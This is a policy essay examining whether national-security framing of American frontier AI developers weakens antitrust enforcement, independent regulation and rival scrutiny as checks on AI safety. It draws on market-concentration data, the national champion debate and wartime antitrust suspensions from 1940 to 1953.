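# Does treating AI as a national security asset weaken competitive checks on safety?

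## AI developers, competition law and security policy

National security framing means treating an industry mainly as a source of military or geopolitical strength and judging policy towards it by that standard. Governments have long treated shipyards, aircraft makers and telephone networks this way, and the United States in particular now treats the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. Those companies are also subject to antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law. It forbids cartels, the abuse of monopoly power and mergers that harm competition. Whether national security framing loosens these restraints, and whether AI becomes less safe if it does, depends on who the companies are, how many there are and what constrains them now.

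### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five American companies lead in computing capacity, or "compute": OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX acquired. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

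Compute is only one way to define the frontier. According to Epoch AI's (2026) notes on these estimates, the frontier in principle also includes poorer developers whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading firms together still earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in capability is smaller. The same page ranks a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai as the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) in cyber capabilities, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

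Some of the five American companies also rent computing capacity from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents primarily from Amazon and Google, a direct rival, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A developer that rents its chips from a competitor may be reluctant to criticize that competitor's safety record.

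### Why they are few, and what pulls the other way

The usual explanation for the small number of leading developers is cost. Training a leading model is very expensive but each use of it costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows, and the firm with the most customers can undercut the rest. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded from this that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Scarce data, chips and skilled researchers strengthen the tendency. A leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its initial training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

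Established technology companies have a further advantage because they control things that newcomers need. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, names four: computing resources, data, access to existing models, and the channels through which products reach customers. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examine each layer of the supply chain and similarly find that a booming market in applications depends on an oligopoly in chips, cloud computing and models. Financial pressure may further reduce the number of competitors. Holyoak (2025), in *Antitrust and AI*, a speech she gave as a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), predicted that investors would eventually tire of funding unprofitable products, and that pressure to consolidate would follow.

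Distillation and open-weight models work against consolidation. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because it needs a teacher, distillation helps firms catch up with the frontier but cannot by itself advance it. Open-weight models limit prices. Meta released a closed frontier model in October 2026 and gave away the weights of another three days later. Patience (2026), in the analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI*, observed that open-weight models can set the price without winning much of the market.

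CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, published a study by the consultancy RBB Economics that argues the AI market is healthy (CCIA, 2026). The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the study is useful. The price of performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, fell from about $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in late 2022 to about $0.40 at the end of 2025. The top place on one coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months, and 78% of companies use two or more families of models. On one gateway that gives programmers access to many firms' models, the three largest American developers' combined share of use fell from about 72% to 29% in a year.

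These figures are compatible with a frontier of only a few developers. The price of GPT-4-level performance is the price of an older capability, and Vipra and Korinek themselves expected intense competition behind the leaders. Gateway users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most customers do. The turnover does show that no leader is secure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025, reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and overtook OpenAI. The frontier seems to consist of a few developers whose ranking is not settled.

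### American antitrust law in brief

In 1882 a lawyer for Standard Oil combined 14 refining companies in a trust that could set output and prices for all of them, and sugar, lead and other industries copied the arrangement. Congress responded with the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolisation and attempts at it (Chambers, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). In 1914 Congress added the Clayton Act, now used mainly against harmful mergers, and the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition.

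Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as unlawful without further inquiry. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it promotes it. Companies that want to cooperate now have less official guidance, because at the end of the Biden administration the US antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in April 2000. *Antitrust Agency Insights* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, and that its topics include the sharing of information and data.

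Monopolisation is the offence of excluding rivals to gain or keep a monopoly, so a firm that wins a whole market with a better product has broken no law. Holyoak worried about AI developers using a strategy that economists call "open early, closed late", in which they offer other businesses cheap and generous access to a model until those businesses depend on it, then restrict access or raise the fees.

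The government reviews mergers before they happen, and in 2026 companies must generally notify it in advance of deals worth more than $133.9 million (Morrison Foerster, *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*, 2026). If officials object, they can sue to block the deal or settle. A settlement is often a consent decree, in which a firm accepts conditions without a trial and a court approves them. A 1956 decree, for example, required the telephone company AT&T to license all its patents, more than 7,800 of them, free of royalties (Corrigan).

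Two federal agencies share this work, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice and the FTC. The Justice Department has always answered to the president, but Congress limited the president's control of the FTC. No party could hold more than three of its five seats, and a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without any such reason, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. The remaining commissioners are all Republicans (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Both agencies now answer to the president, who also decides security policy.

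Antitrust enforcement has not stopped, however. Both agencies kept the previous administration's 2023 merger guidelines, and The Global Legal Post describes current officials as "deal-friendly" in merger control but committed to enforcing the law. State governments and private parties can also bring antitrust cases, and the president cannot dismiss them.

### Measuring concentration

Officials need a number for how concentrated a market is, and they generally use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms:

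HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. For n firms with equal shares, the index is n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n. It is therefore 10,000 for a single firm, 3,333 for three equal firms, 2,000 for five and 1,667 for six.

*Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines classifies a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption with evidence. When firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, so a merger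 between two of five equal firms adds 800 points.

For illustration, one can treat the five American developers as the whole market and use Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute to calculate their market shares.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
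| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The result depends much less on the exact share estimates than on which firms count as competitors. If five firms make up the whole market, the index is at least 2,000, its value when their shares are equal. If many very small developers together held a tenth of the market, the index would drop to just under 1,800. Even then, a merger between the two smallest of the five would add about 264 points and trigger the presumption.

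In a real case the agencies would first have to define the market, which is unusually hard with AI. Holyoak asked whether general-purpose models compete with search engines, photo editors, lawyers or designers of weapons systems, and left the question open. The HHI also doesn't measure conduct. A market of five firms can have an HHI of 2,219 whether they compete for every customer or avoid competing with one another, and a high HHI is not in itself illegal.

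### Three checks on developers

A competitive check is a restraint that a firm faces because it has rivals, such as their scrutiny, or because officials enforce competition law. Independent regulation belongs with these checks, though it is not strictly one of them, because a government that regards a few companies as strategic assets has a similar reason to relax it.

Antitrust enforcement means officials' power and willingness to block mergers and to punish companies for forming cartels or shutting out rivals. It could affect safety by preserving competition, so that customers and governments can leave a careless developer for another. But fear of enforcement might also discourage developers from agreeing on common precautions.

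An independent regulator is an agency that can investigate and penalise a company without the consent of officials who want that company to succeed. It could delay a dangerous model even when doing so weakens the country's position relative to a rival state.

Rival developers scrutinise one another's products by testing, criticising and comparing them. They have the skill to find flaws that outsiders would miss and a commercial motive to publicise them. Vipra and Korinek warn, however, that developers who evaluate one another's models may agree to be lenient, which would remove that motive.

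Losing a competitive check does not necessarily make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek also explain that competition could push developers to skimp on safety research and release models too early, in which case a single responsible developer would be preferable to a race. But they argue that large firms with monopoly profits could build dangerous capabilities faster, and that concentration makes regulatory capture more likely, where a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it supervises.

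A security framing might remove these checks, for instance if officials drop a case against a company whose models the armed forces need. Lobbyists have an interest in that outcome, and by 2023 Vipra and Korinek already saw the race with China as a rhetorical tool for large technology companies. The framing might also change very little, since courts, state governments and private litigants have their own duties and interests. It might even add checks that commercial rivalry did not provide, such as the outside audits that followed from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Security arguments can support either fewer firms or more. Some officials want national champions, domestic firms that a government favours so that they can match foreign rivals. Corrigan, also concerned with national strength, argues that a handful of developers building nearly identical systems would share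 the same blind spots and leave the country open to technological surprise.

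## The argument for protecting large national AI firms, and its critics

The argument that a country should protect its largest technology companies because it needs them against a foreign rival is older than ChatGPT. In April 2018 a press photographer photographed the notes that Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, brought to a congressional hearing. If anyone raised a break-up, he planned to answer that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the argument's later use in organised lobbying. In 2021 the trade association CCIA opposed several antitrust bills on national security grounds, and twelve former security officials signed a letter to the same effect. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations close to, or funded by, the big technology companies.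 These ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to reject it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has defended it at length. The case in ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* and its other papers rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI will largely decide which countries are strong, militarily and economically.
2. Only very large companies can pay to develop it.
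3. Antitrust action or heavy regulation would shrink those companies or their research.
4. A rival state, in practice China, would then gain on the United States.

ITIF concludes that the government should not break up or otherwise weaken these companies, and it extends this reasoning to regulation. According to ITIF's *Big Tech Policy*, its Aegis Project opposes domestic and foreign laws that undermine the competitive position of major American technology companies.

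The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that losing ground to China would matter more than whatever the antitrust case or the regulation would have protected. Evidence could in principle settle the four listed premises, but people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about this one, because it is a judgement about what matters.

Critics on the left and the right reject the argument. Sitaraman (2020), a progressive legal scholar, called it both weak and backwards in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*. Ellis and Frederick (2022) reached much the same view in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that also accuses the tech companies of suppressing speech.

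### How large a frontier developer must be

A lead at the frontier has some military value. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had thought it too dangerous for general release. A five-month lead can matter a great deal in cyber operations.

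It is also a short time. National strength depends on how widely a country uses AI as well as on who has the best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops*, argued that China could gain from using cheap open models in factories, robots and laboratories. Such use yields specialised data that American developers could not easily replicate, even if their models stayed ahead on benchmarks. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warned that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

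ITIF's argument about cost is stronger. It says computing for a model like GPT-4 costs far more than $100 million, and notes that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres and energy. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* adds that in 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined.

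But that total includes research on phones, online shopping and much else, and only two of the five companies, Alphabet and Meta, own one of the five leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers that reached the frontier using rented computing capacity. Companies that own the data centres probably do have to be very large, but those that train the models may not need to be.

The example of Chinese developers partly supports this, since they earn far less than their American rivals but trail them by only months. However, some of their success depends on American models. According to the House report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models for distillation. Distillation helps a company follow the leading developers but doesn't help it overtake them.

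Sitaraman accepts that AI research is expensive but disputes that monopoly profits must pay for it. He points out that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp, so a company could still afford research after a break-up. He also wants the government to spend much more on research and open a pool of public data to smaller developers. ITIF answers that the federal debt rules out large new subsidies. Sitaraman gave no figure for the public spending he proposed, and the $500 billion of planned private investment would be hard to match. Investors have since become another source of money, funding unprofitable developers for years.

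Even if only large companies can afford the research, they may have little reason to do it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter suggested that monopolists might innovate more than firms in competitive markets, since they have the money. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that monopolists have less to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current product and a better one would earn $12 billion. The monopolist gains only $2 billion a year by inventing it, because the new sales replace the old ones, while a newcomer could gain the full $12 billion. AT&T behaved as Arrow's theory predicts. Ellis and Frederick recount that one of its engineers built a telephone answering machine in the 1930s, and managers suppressed it for more than 20 years because they feared that people would make fewer calls.

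Arrow's point applies only weakly to today's frontier developers, who must keep replacing their own models or lose customers to one another. ITIF itself praises the rivalry among the large companies. The danger is that protection would weaken that rivalry over time. *Antitrust and Industrial Policy* treats antitrust as a kind of industrial policy that works through pressure rather than rewards, because companies that have to compete must keep improving. It quotes George Romney, who ran American Motors in the 1950s and compared companies that lack rivals to boxing champions who grow flabby without opponents.

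Ellis and Frederick add that companies spend their research budgets on their commercial interests, which for Google may mean better search algorithms. They expected military innovation to come from newer companies such as Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX. SpaceX's later rise in AI supports their confidence in newcomers, and it also shows that a newcomer can quickly become one of the largest firms.

Sitaraman's other objection is that a government with few suppliers comes to depend on them. He expects large technology companies to raise prices and gain power over the government, as the big weapons makers did with the Defense Department. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, made a similar point when he defended the antitrust case against the chipmaker Qualcomm, warning that a single national champion is a single point of failure. Sitaraman also borrows an idea from James Madison,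 arguing that many companies with different interests will lobby against one another, while a few with the same interests can capture the government. For safety, this may be his most important argument, because a regulator needs some political freedom to act against the companies it supervises.

### Xerox and other defeated monopolists

ITIF's most striking example is Xerox, the American company that invented modern copier technology. ProMarket's *How US Antitrust Enforcement Against Xerox Promoted Innovation by Japanese Competitors* says the authorities accused Xerox of monopolisation in 1972, when it had close to 95% of the market and had sued IBM for patent infringement as soon as IBM introduced a competing copier. According to ProMarket, Xerox settled in 1975 with a consent decree that required it to license all its copier patents, domestic and foreign, to any third party. ITIF's *US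 Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025) says that within four years Xerox's American market share had fallen below 14%, and Japanese companies such as Canon and Toshiba had taken most of the share it lost.

The economist Robin Mamrak has since confirmed part of ITIF's account, finding that the decree increased innovation in copiers, but only among Xerox's Japanese competitors. American consumers benefited from the results. According to Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), Mamrak expects such a remedy to work only when patents are the main barrier to entry and the entrants are well placed to use the technology. Patents are not the main barrier in frontier AI, so a closer equivalent of the Xerox decree would be an order to hand over model weights or training data.

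Both sides also cite other cases, often the same ones. In *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (2025), Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, credits the 1956 decree that opened AT&T's patents with the early growth of Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Intel. ITIF replies that Siemens and Ericsson got AT&T's transistor technology too. ITIF also says the long case against IBM made the company's leaders timid and left it much weaker. Sitaraman, following the legal scholar Tim Wu, says the case gave Microsoft, Lotus and Apple room to grow.

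These accounts are compatible, because ITIF mostly describes what happened to the leading company, while its critics mostly describe what happened to the country's industry. For an argument about national strength, the industry is the better measure. By that measure, the critics have the stronger case in semiconductors and personal computers, and ITIF does in copiers. ITIF can also cite consumer electronics, where it says Japanese companies benefited after the government forced RCA to give away its patents. Antitrust remedies seem to help a country when its own new companies are ready to use what the remedy makes available.

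The design of a remedy can affect who benefits. Xerox had to grant licenses to anyone, but the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing by large platforms, excluded companies under Chinese government control from its protections, as Ellis and Frederick note. Excluding foreign rivals would prevent a direct transfer of technology, but it would not spare a company the distraction that ITIF blames for IBM's decline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* takes a middle position, in which courts would keep to antitrust principles but take more account of how break-ups or compulsory data-sharing might affect national security.

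The R Street Institute's *Putting American AI Innovation First in Antitrust* cites the Xerox case to argue against stricter enforcement. It grants that American consumers got lower prices but gives more weight to the loss of an industry to foreigners. More research on copiers could not settle whether that loss outweighs the lower prices. With AI there is more to weigh, including privacy, free speech, and the value of an official who can stop a dangerous release. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months of its lead the United States would lose through enforcement. Even a good estimate would not settle whether an independent check on developers is worth losing three months, or twelve, because that is a value judgement.

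### How China treats its own companies

In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, warned that nobody was going to break up the large Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute has pointed out that the Chinese government has since tightened antitrust enforcement against several of them, including Alibaba and Tencent. Some observers see this as an attempt to bring private companies back under state control. The enforcement is evidence that Beijing is willing to act against its national champions, but not that it values competition for its own sake.

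Competition among Chinese AI developers is nonetheless intense. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes a market of 5,100 AI firms that even Beijing struggles to steer. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of a leading model by 75%. More than thirty provincial governments finance rival developers, each hoping to claim credit for the next success.

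Public money makes some of this rivalry possible. The House report says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. ITIF is therefore right that American companies face competitors with state support. But its account of a government funding national champions is incomplete, because the Chinese state often funds several companies to compete with one another. This arrangement may not last, as Lin reports that the price wars have already severely weakened mid-sized firms.

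Sitaraman and the Heritage authors also doubt that the largest American companies compete with China on their country's behalf. Apple reportedly agreed in 2016 to a deal worth about $275 billion to help develop China's economy and technology. According to Ellis and Frederick, a tenth of the AI research labs of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in China at the end of 2020. Sitaraman argues that such ties give Beijing leverage over the companies and, through them, over Washington. This evidence is several years old, though, and has little bearing on OpenAI or Anthropic.

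### Slater's objection and what followed

Slater answered the national champion argument at the Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington on 2 April 2025. She said technology companies were asking for government support as "de facto, quasi national champions" in the AI race, and wanted the government not to apply antitrust law to them for the time being. She said that antitrust law contains no such defence and that the companies' argument, taken to its logical conclusion, was "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption", according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025). She recalled that AT&T had made a similar argument about the Cold War in the 1980s, and that the Justice Department broke up the company anyway. In her September speech on innovation, she warned that national champions too often become "national chokepoints".

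In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater presented antitrust enforcement as a way to win the AI race. She called antitrust a scalpel and regulation a sledgehammer, arguing that early rules constrain a whole industry and favour established companies that can afford to comply. An official can thus defend one check on AI developers and oppose another, both for reasons of national strength. Sitaraman, by contrast, wants both antitrust enforcement and regulation. The AI Now Institute observes in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that AI companies described themselves as pro-regulation in 2023 and that their promises proved fickle.

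American policy then moved both toward protecting large AI firms and toward opening them to competition. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that described a race for "global dominance" and, as White & Case's *Eyes on AI* reports, called for a review of FTC investigations. This meant checking the agency's cases against a national AI strategy, though it fell well short of an exemption for AI firms. In September a federal court ordered Google, which had illegally monopolised internet search, to share important data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, as the Justice Department had requested.

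Slater lost her post in February 2026. Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026) reports that she had repeatedly lost disputes with senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* reports that the White House had asked her to resign. The latest dispute concerned a settlement with Live Nation, which sells concert tickets. Neither account mentions AI or national security as a cause. The division lost its most prominent critic of the national champion argument, but her removal seems to have had more to do with ordinary deal-making than with China.

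### Security arguments for more competitors

A government can treat AI as a strategic asset without favouring a few firms. In July 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on competition that rejected tolerating domestic monopolies as a way to counter foreign ones. It called instead for innovation by firms of all sizes.

In November 2026, Republican Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China respectively, made a more specific version of this argument. They had asked whether American businesses must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Many businesses have chosen the Chinese models. Airbnb uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the maker of the coding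 tool Cursor built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairs fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment from ZTE.

The chairs' main remedy is to build an American alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they asked the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use those developers' products. ITIF had cited the Chinese threat as a reason to protect large companies, while the chairs cited it as a reason to subsidize competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

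It is less certain that their plan would increase competition overall. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in October were Chinese, so a wider ban would remove some of the strongest price competition American developers face. Two of the American open-weight developers that might benefit, Meta and Nvidia, are themselves very large companies. The AI Now Institute raised a similar concern about an earlier plan for a national pool of computing power for researchers, which would probably have had to rent its machines from the large cloud companies.

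More competitors would not necessarily make models safer, either. The chairs warn that because the weights of Zhipu's model are public, anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same would be true of an equally capable American model with public weights.

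## Antitrust cases dropped or weakened for security reasons, 1940 to 1984

Between 1940 and 1984, American companies facing antitrust cases argued that the country needed them for its security, and the argument often worked. When it did, the company had usually told officials in the War, Navy or State Department that the case would slow production or damage the country's position abroad. Those officials then took the objection to the Justice Department as their own. If the antitrust lawyers refused to give way, the president decided, and the lawyers often had to postpone the case, narrow it or settle for less.

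*How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (O'Keefe 2020) collects eleven episodes in which security or foreign policy affected American antitrust enforcement. Cullen O'Keefe was then a policy researcher at OpenAI and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and OpenAI has an interest in how antitrust law treats AI developers. But most of his evidence comes from historians and legal scholars who wrote before OpenAI existed, and government records confirm important parts of it.

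### The wartime moratorium

In July 1941, 56 corporations held almost three quarters of American defence supply contracts by value. Fowler Hamilton, who ran the National Defense Section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* (1942) that this was a reason to enforce antitrust law more firmly. He thought managers used to restricted output and high prices would be slow to expand because they feared having too much capacity after the war. The division had already found collusion that limited American production of aluminium, magnesium, machine tools and military optical instruments.

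The officials who bought weapons had few suppliers to choose from. In April 1941 the government made its first, modest compromise on antitrust enforcement. Attorney General Robert Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for joint action that a defence agency had requested in writing, as long as the Justice Department had cleared the general plan. Committees of businessmen could gather information and give advice, but they could not set policy for their industry or coerce anyone, and the department kept the right to seek an injunction. TIME reported that manufacturers had until then worried about what Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division, would do if they met. Under Jackson's rules, aircraft makers licensed patents to one another and other industries saved tin, cork and chrome, while antitrust law remained in force.

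Jackson's promise covered new cooperation, so Arnold could still prosecute old cartels. Companies complained about his cases to the War and Navy Departments, which told the White House that the investigations were interfering with munitions production.

On 20 March 1942 the new attorney general, Francis Biddle, joined Arnold and the Secretaries of War and the Navy in proposing a procedure for such disputes. Biddle and the relevant Secretary would examine whether each case would seriously interfere with the war. If they disagreed, the Secretary could stop the case by letter, though Biddle could appeal to the president. The four men promised to publish every decision and never to delay a prosecution for defrauding the government. They would also ask Congress to extend the time limits for prosecution, so that no company could escape by waiting.

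President Roosevelt approved the same day. In his *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*, he wrote, "The war effort must come first and everything else must wait." He also asked for a separate study of each case and warned companies not to use the crisis to avoid just penalties. These safeguards were real, but the procedure put the burden on the antitrust lawyers, because a Secretary could stop a case with one letter and Biddle then had to ask a wartime president to overrule his own military departments.

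The Secretaries used this power freely. The journalist I. F. Stone, whom O'Keefe quotes, counted 21 stopped cases in 1943, including five against the chemical company du Pont and two against General Electric. Bernard Hollander, who joined the Antitrust Division a few years after the war, put the number at about 25. Hollander remembered an executive order that had suspended nearly all antitrust work until 30 June 1945. The letters of 1942 describe a narrower power, a veto over individual cases, but its use expanded. According to Stone, the Secretaries at first mostly stopped cases in which a grand jury had already brought charges, and later began to stop investigations before any charges, including one into the Hawaiian pineapple industry. Stone believed that the corporate lawyers and bankers who staffed the military departments were protecting their friends and former clients. He was a hostile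 source, but it seems unlikely that the pineapple investigation could have seriously interfered with the war.

In 1943 Arnold tried to bring criminal price-fixing charges against the railroads. His targets included Averell Harriman, chairman of the Union Pacific. The government quashed the indictment, citing national defence. Arnold concluded that the administration would not support vigorous enforcement and resigned. By then Congress had cut his division's budget for the first time in his tenure.

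Hollander recalled that the division brought many cartel and price-fixing cases after the war, so the promise to resume was at least partly kept. But some delays outlasted the war. In February 1945 Wendell Berge, who led the Antitrust Division, cited the war emergency when he postponed part of a 1941 decree against nitrogen producers until July 1947, almost two years after the war ended (Berge, 1945, *U.S. v. Allied Chemical & Dye Corp*).

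### Synthetic rubber, where security favoured enforcement

On 25 March 1942, five days after the joint letter, Arnold's division obtained a consent decree against Standard Oil of New Jersey. In the 1920s Standard and the German chemical company I.G. Farben had agreed that Farben would stay out of the oil business and Standard out of chemicals. Under their agreements, Standard gave Farben the rights and technical knowledge for butyl, a synthetic rubber, in 1937. The American side later received patents for Buna, a German synthetic rubber, but not the more important knowledge of how to make it, which the Nazi government refused to release. After Pearl Harbor, Japan cut the United States off from its main supply of natural rubber.

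Standard protested that the lawsuit would disrupt its war work, but this time the argument failed. The decree required the American companies to break off relations with I.G. Farben and, while the war lasted, to license the rubber patents royalty-free to anyone who asked. Ten individuals pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid fines of $5,000 each. Synthetic rubber production then grew fast enough to meet the country's emergency needs, although wartime demand would probably have brought in new producers anyway.

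Here the illegal conduct was also contributing to the shortage, so the military had as much reason as the antitrust lawyers to want it stopped. The same was true in 1940, when the division ended an agreement between the American company Bausch & Lomb and the German company Carl Zeiss that restricted sales of military optical instruments.

According to O'Keefe, however, Arnold's rubber case went ahead as part of a compromise in which Roosevelt agreed to suspend other antitrust investigations. TIME's *U.S. At War* gave a similar account, in which the president waited until Arnold had finished with Standard Oil before announcing the new policy. The magazine called the policy a bone for business.

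### The oil cartel

Since the 1920s seven oil companies had been dividing up markets and fixing prices. Five were American: Gulf, Texaco and the companies later called Exxon, Mobil and Chevron. The others were Royal Dutch Shell and Anglo-Iranian, which became BP. Their agreements harmed the American government as a customer. Aramco, a joint venture of American companies in Saudi Arabia, charged the US Navy more than it charged France or Uruguay. The companies also charged more for oil supplied to Europe under the Marshall Plan, the American programme of postwar aid, than they charged their own affiliates.

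The FTC's staff completed a study of the cartel in October 1951. The Justice Department had delayed its own investigation until then, according to records held by the State Department's Office of the Historian. President Truman's security advisers wanted to keep the study secret because it would help Soviet propaganda. After it leaked, they urged him not to prosecute. Truman, who as a senator had said the cartel's sales to the Axis powers approached treason, overruled them. On 23 June 1952 he ordered a grand jury investigation, a step towards criminal charges.

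At first the administration also resisted pressure from Britain. In September the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, asked whether a high-level request to quash the investigation might help. The Secretary of State replied that it would be harmful and useless, according to a memorandum in the Truman Library (1952).

But the government already depended on the oil companies it was investigating. Iran had nationalised Anglo-Iranian's holdings in 1951, and Britain had responded by boycotting Iranian oil, which left the United States responsible for keeping Europe supplied. The companies would have to coordinate their shipments, which risked breaking antitrust law. Truman used his emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to exempt them, over the objections of the Justice Department and the FTC. The State Department then proposed that a consortium of the major companies take over selling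 Iranian oil. The Justice Department preferred to lend Iran money in return for an agreement on exports. Truman chose the consortium, which made it awkward to prosecute its likely members as criminals.

The National Security Council asked the State, Defense and Interior Departments for a joint paper on the case by 5 January 1953. The Justice Department had to present its position in a separate paper. Another record from the Office of the Historian shows that the State Department's economic officials unanimously favoured replacing the criminal proceedings with a civil suit, which could change how the companies did business but could not send anyone to prison.

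On 12 January 1953, eight days before he left office, Truman wrote in his *Letter to the Attorney General on the Grand Jury Investigation* that national security "might be best served" by civil litigation, if the companies agreed to produce the documents that the grand jury had demanded. The companies rejected the offer, according to *World Oil* (1953), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. President Eisenhower's administration still ended the criminal case and filed a civil suit later that year. His Secretary of State warned that even the civil suit would seriously harm foreign relations unless the lawyers took due account of them, according to the council's minutes at the Office of the Historian.

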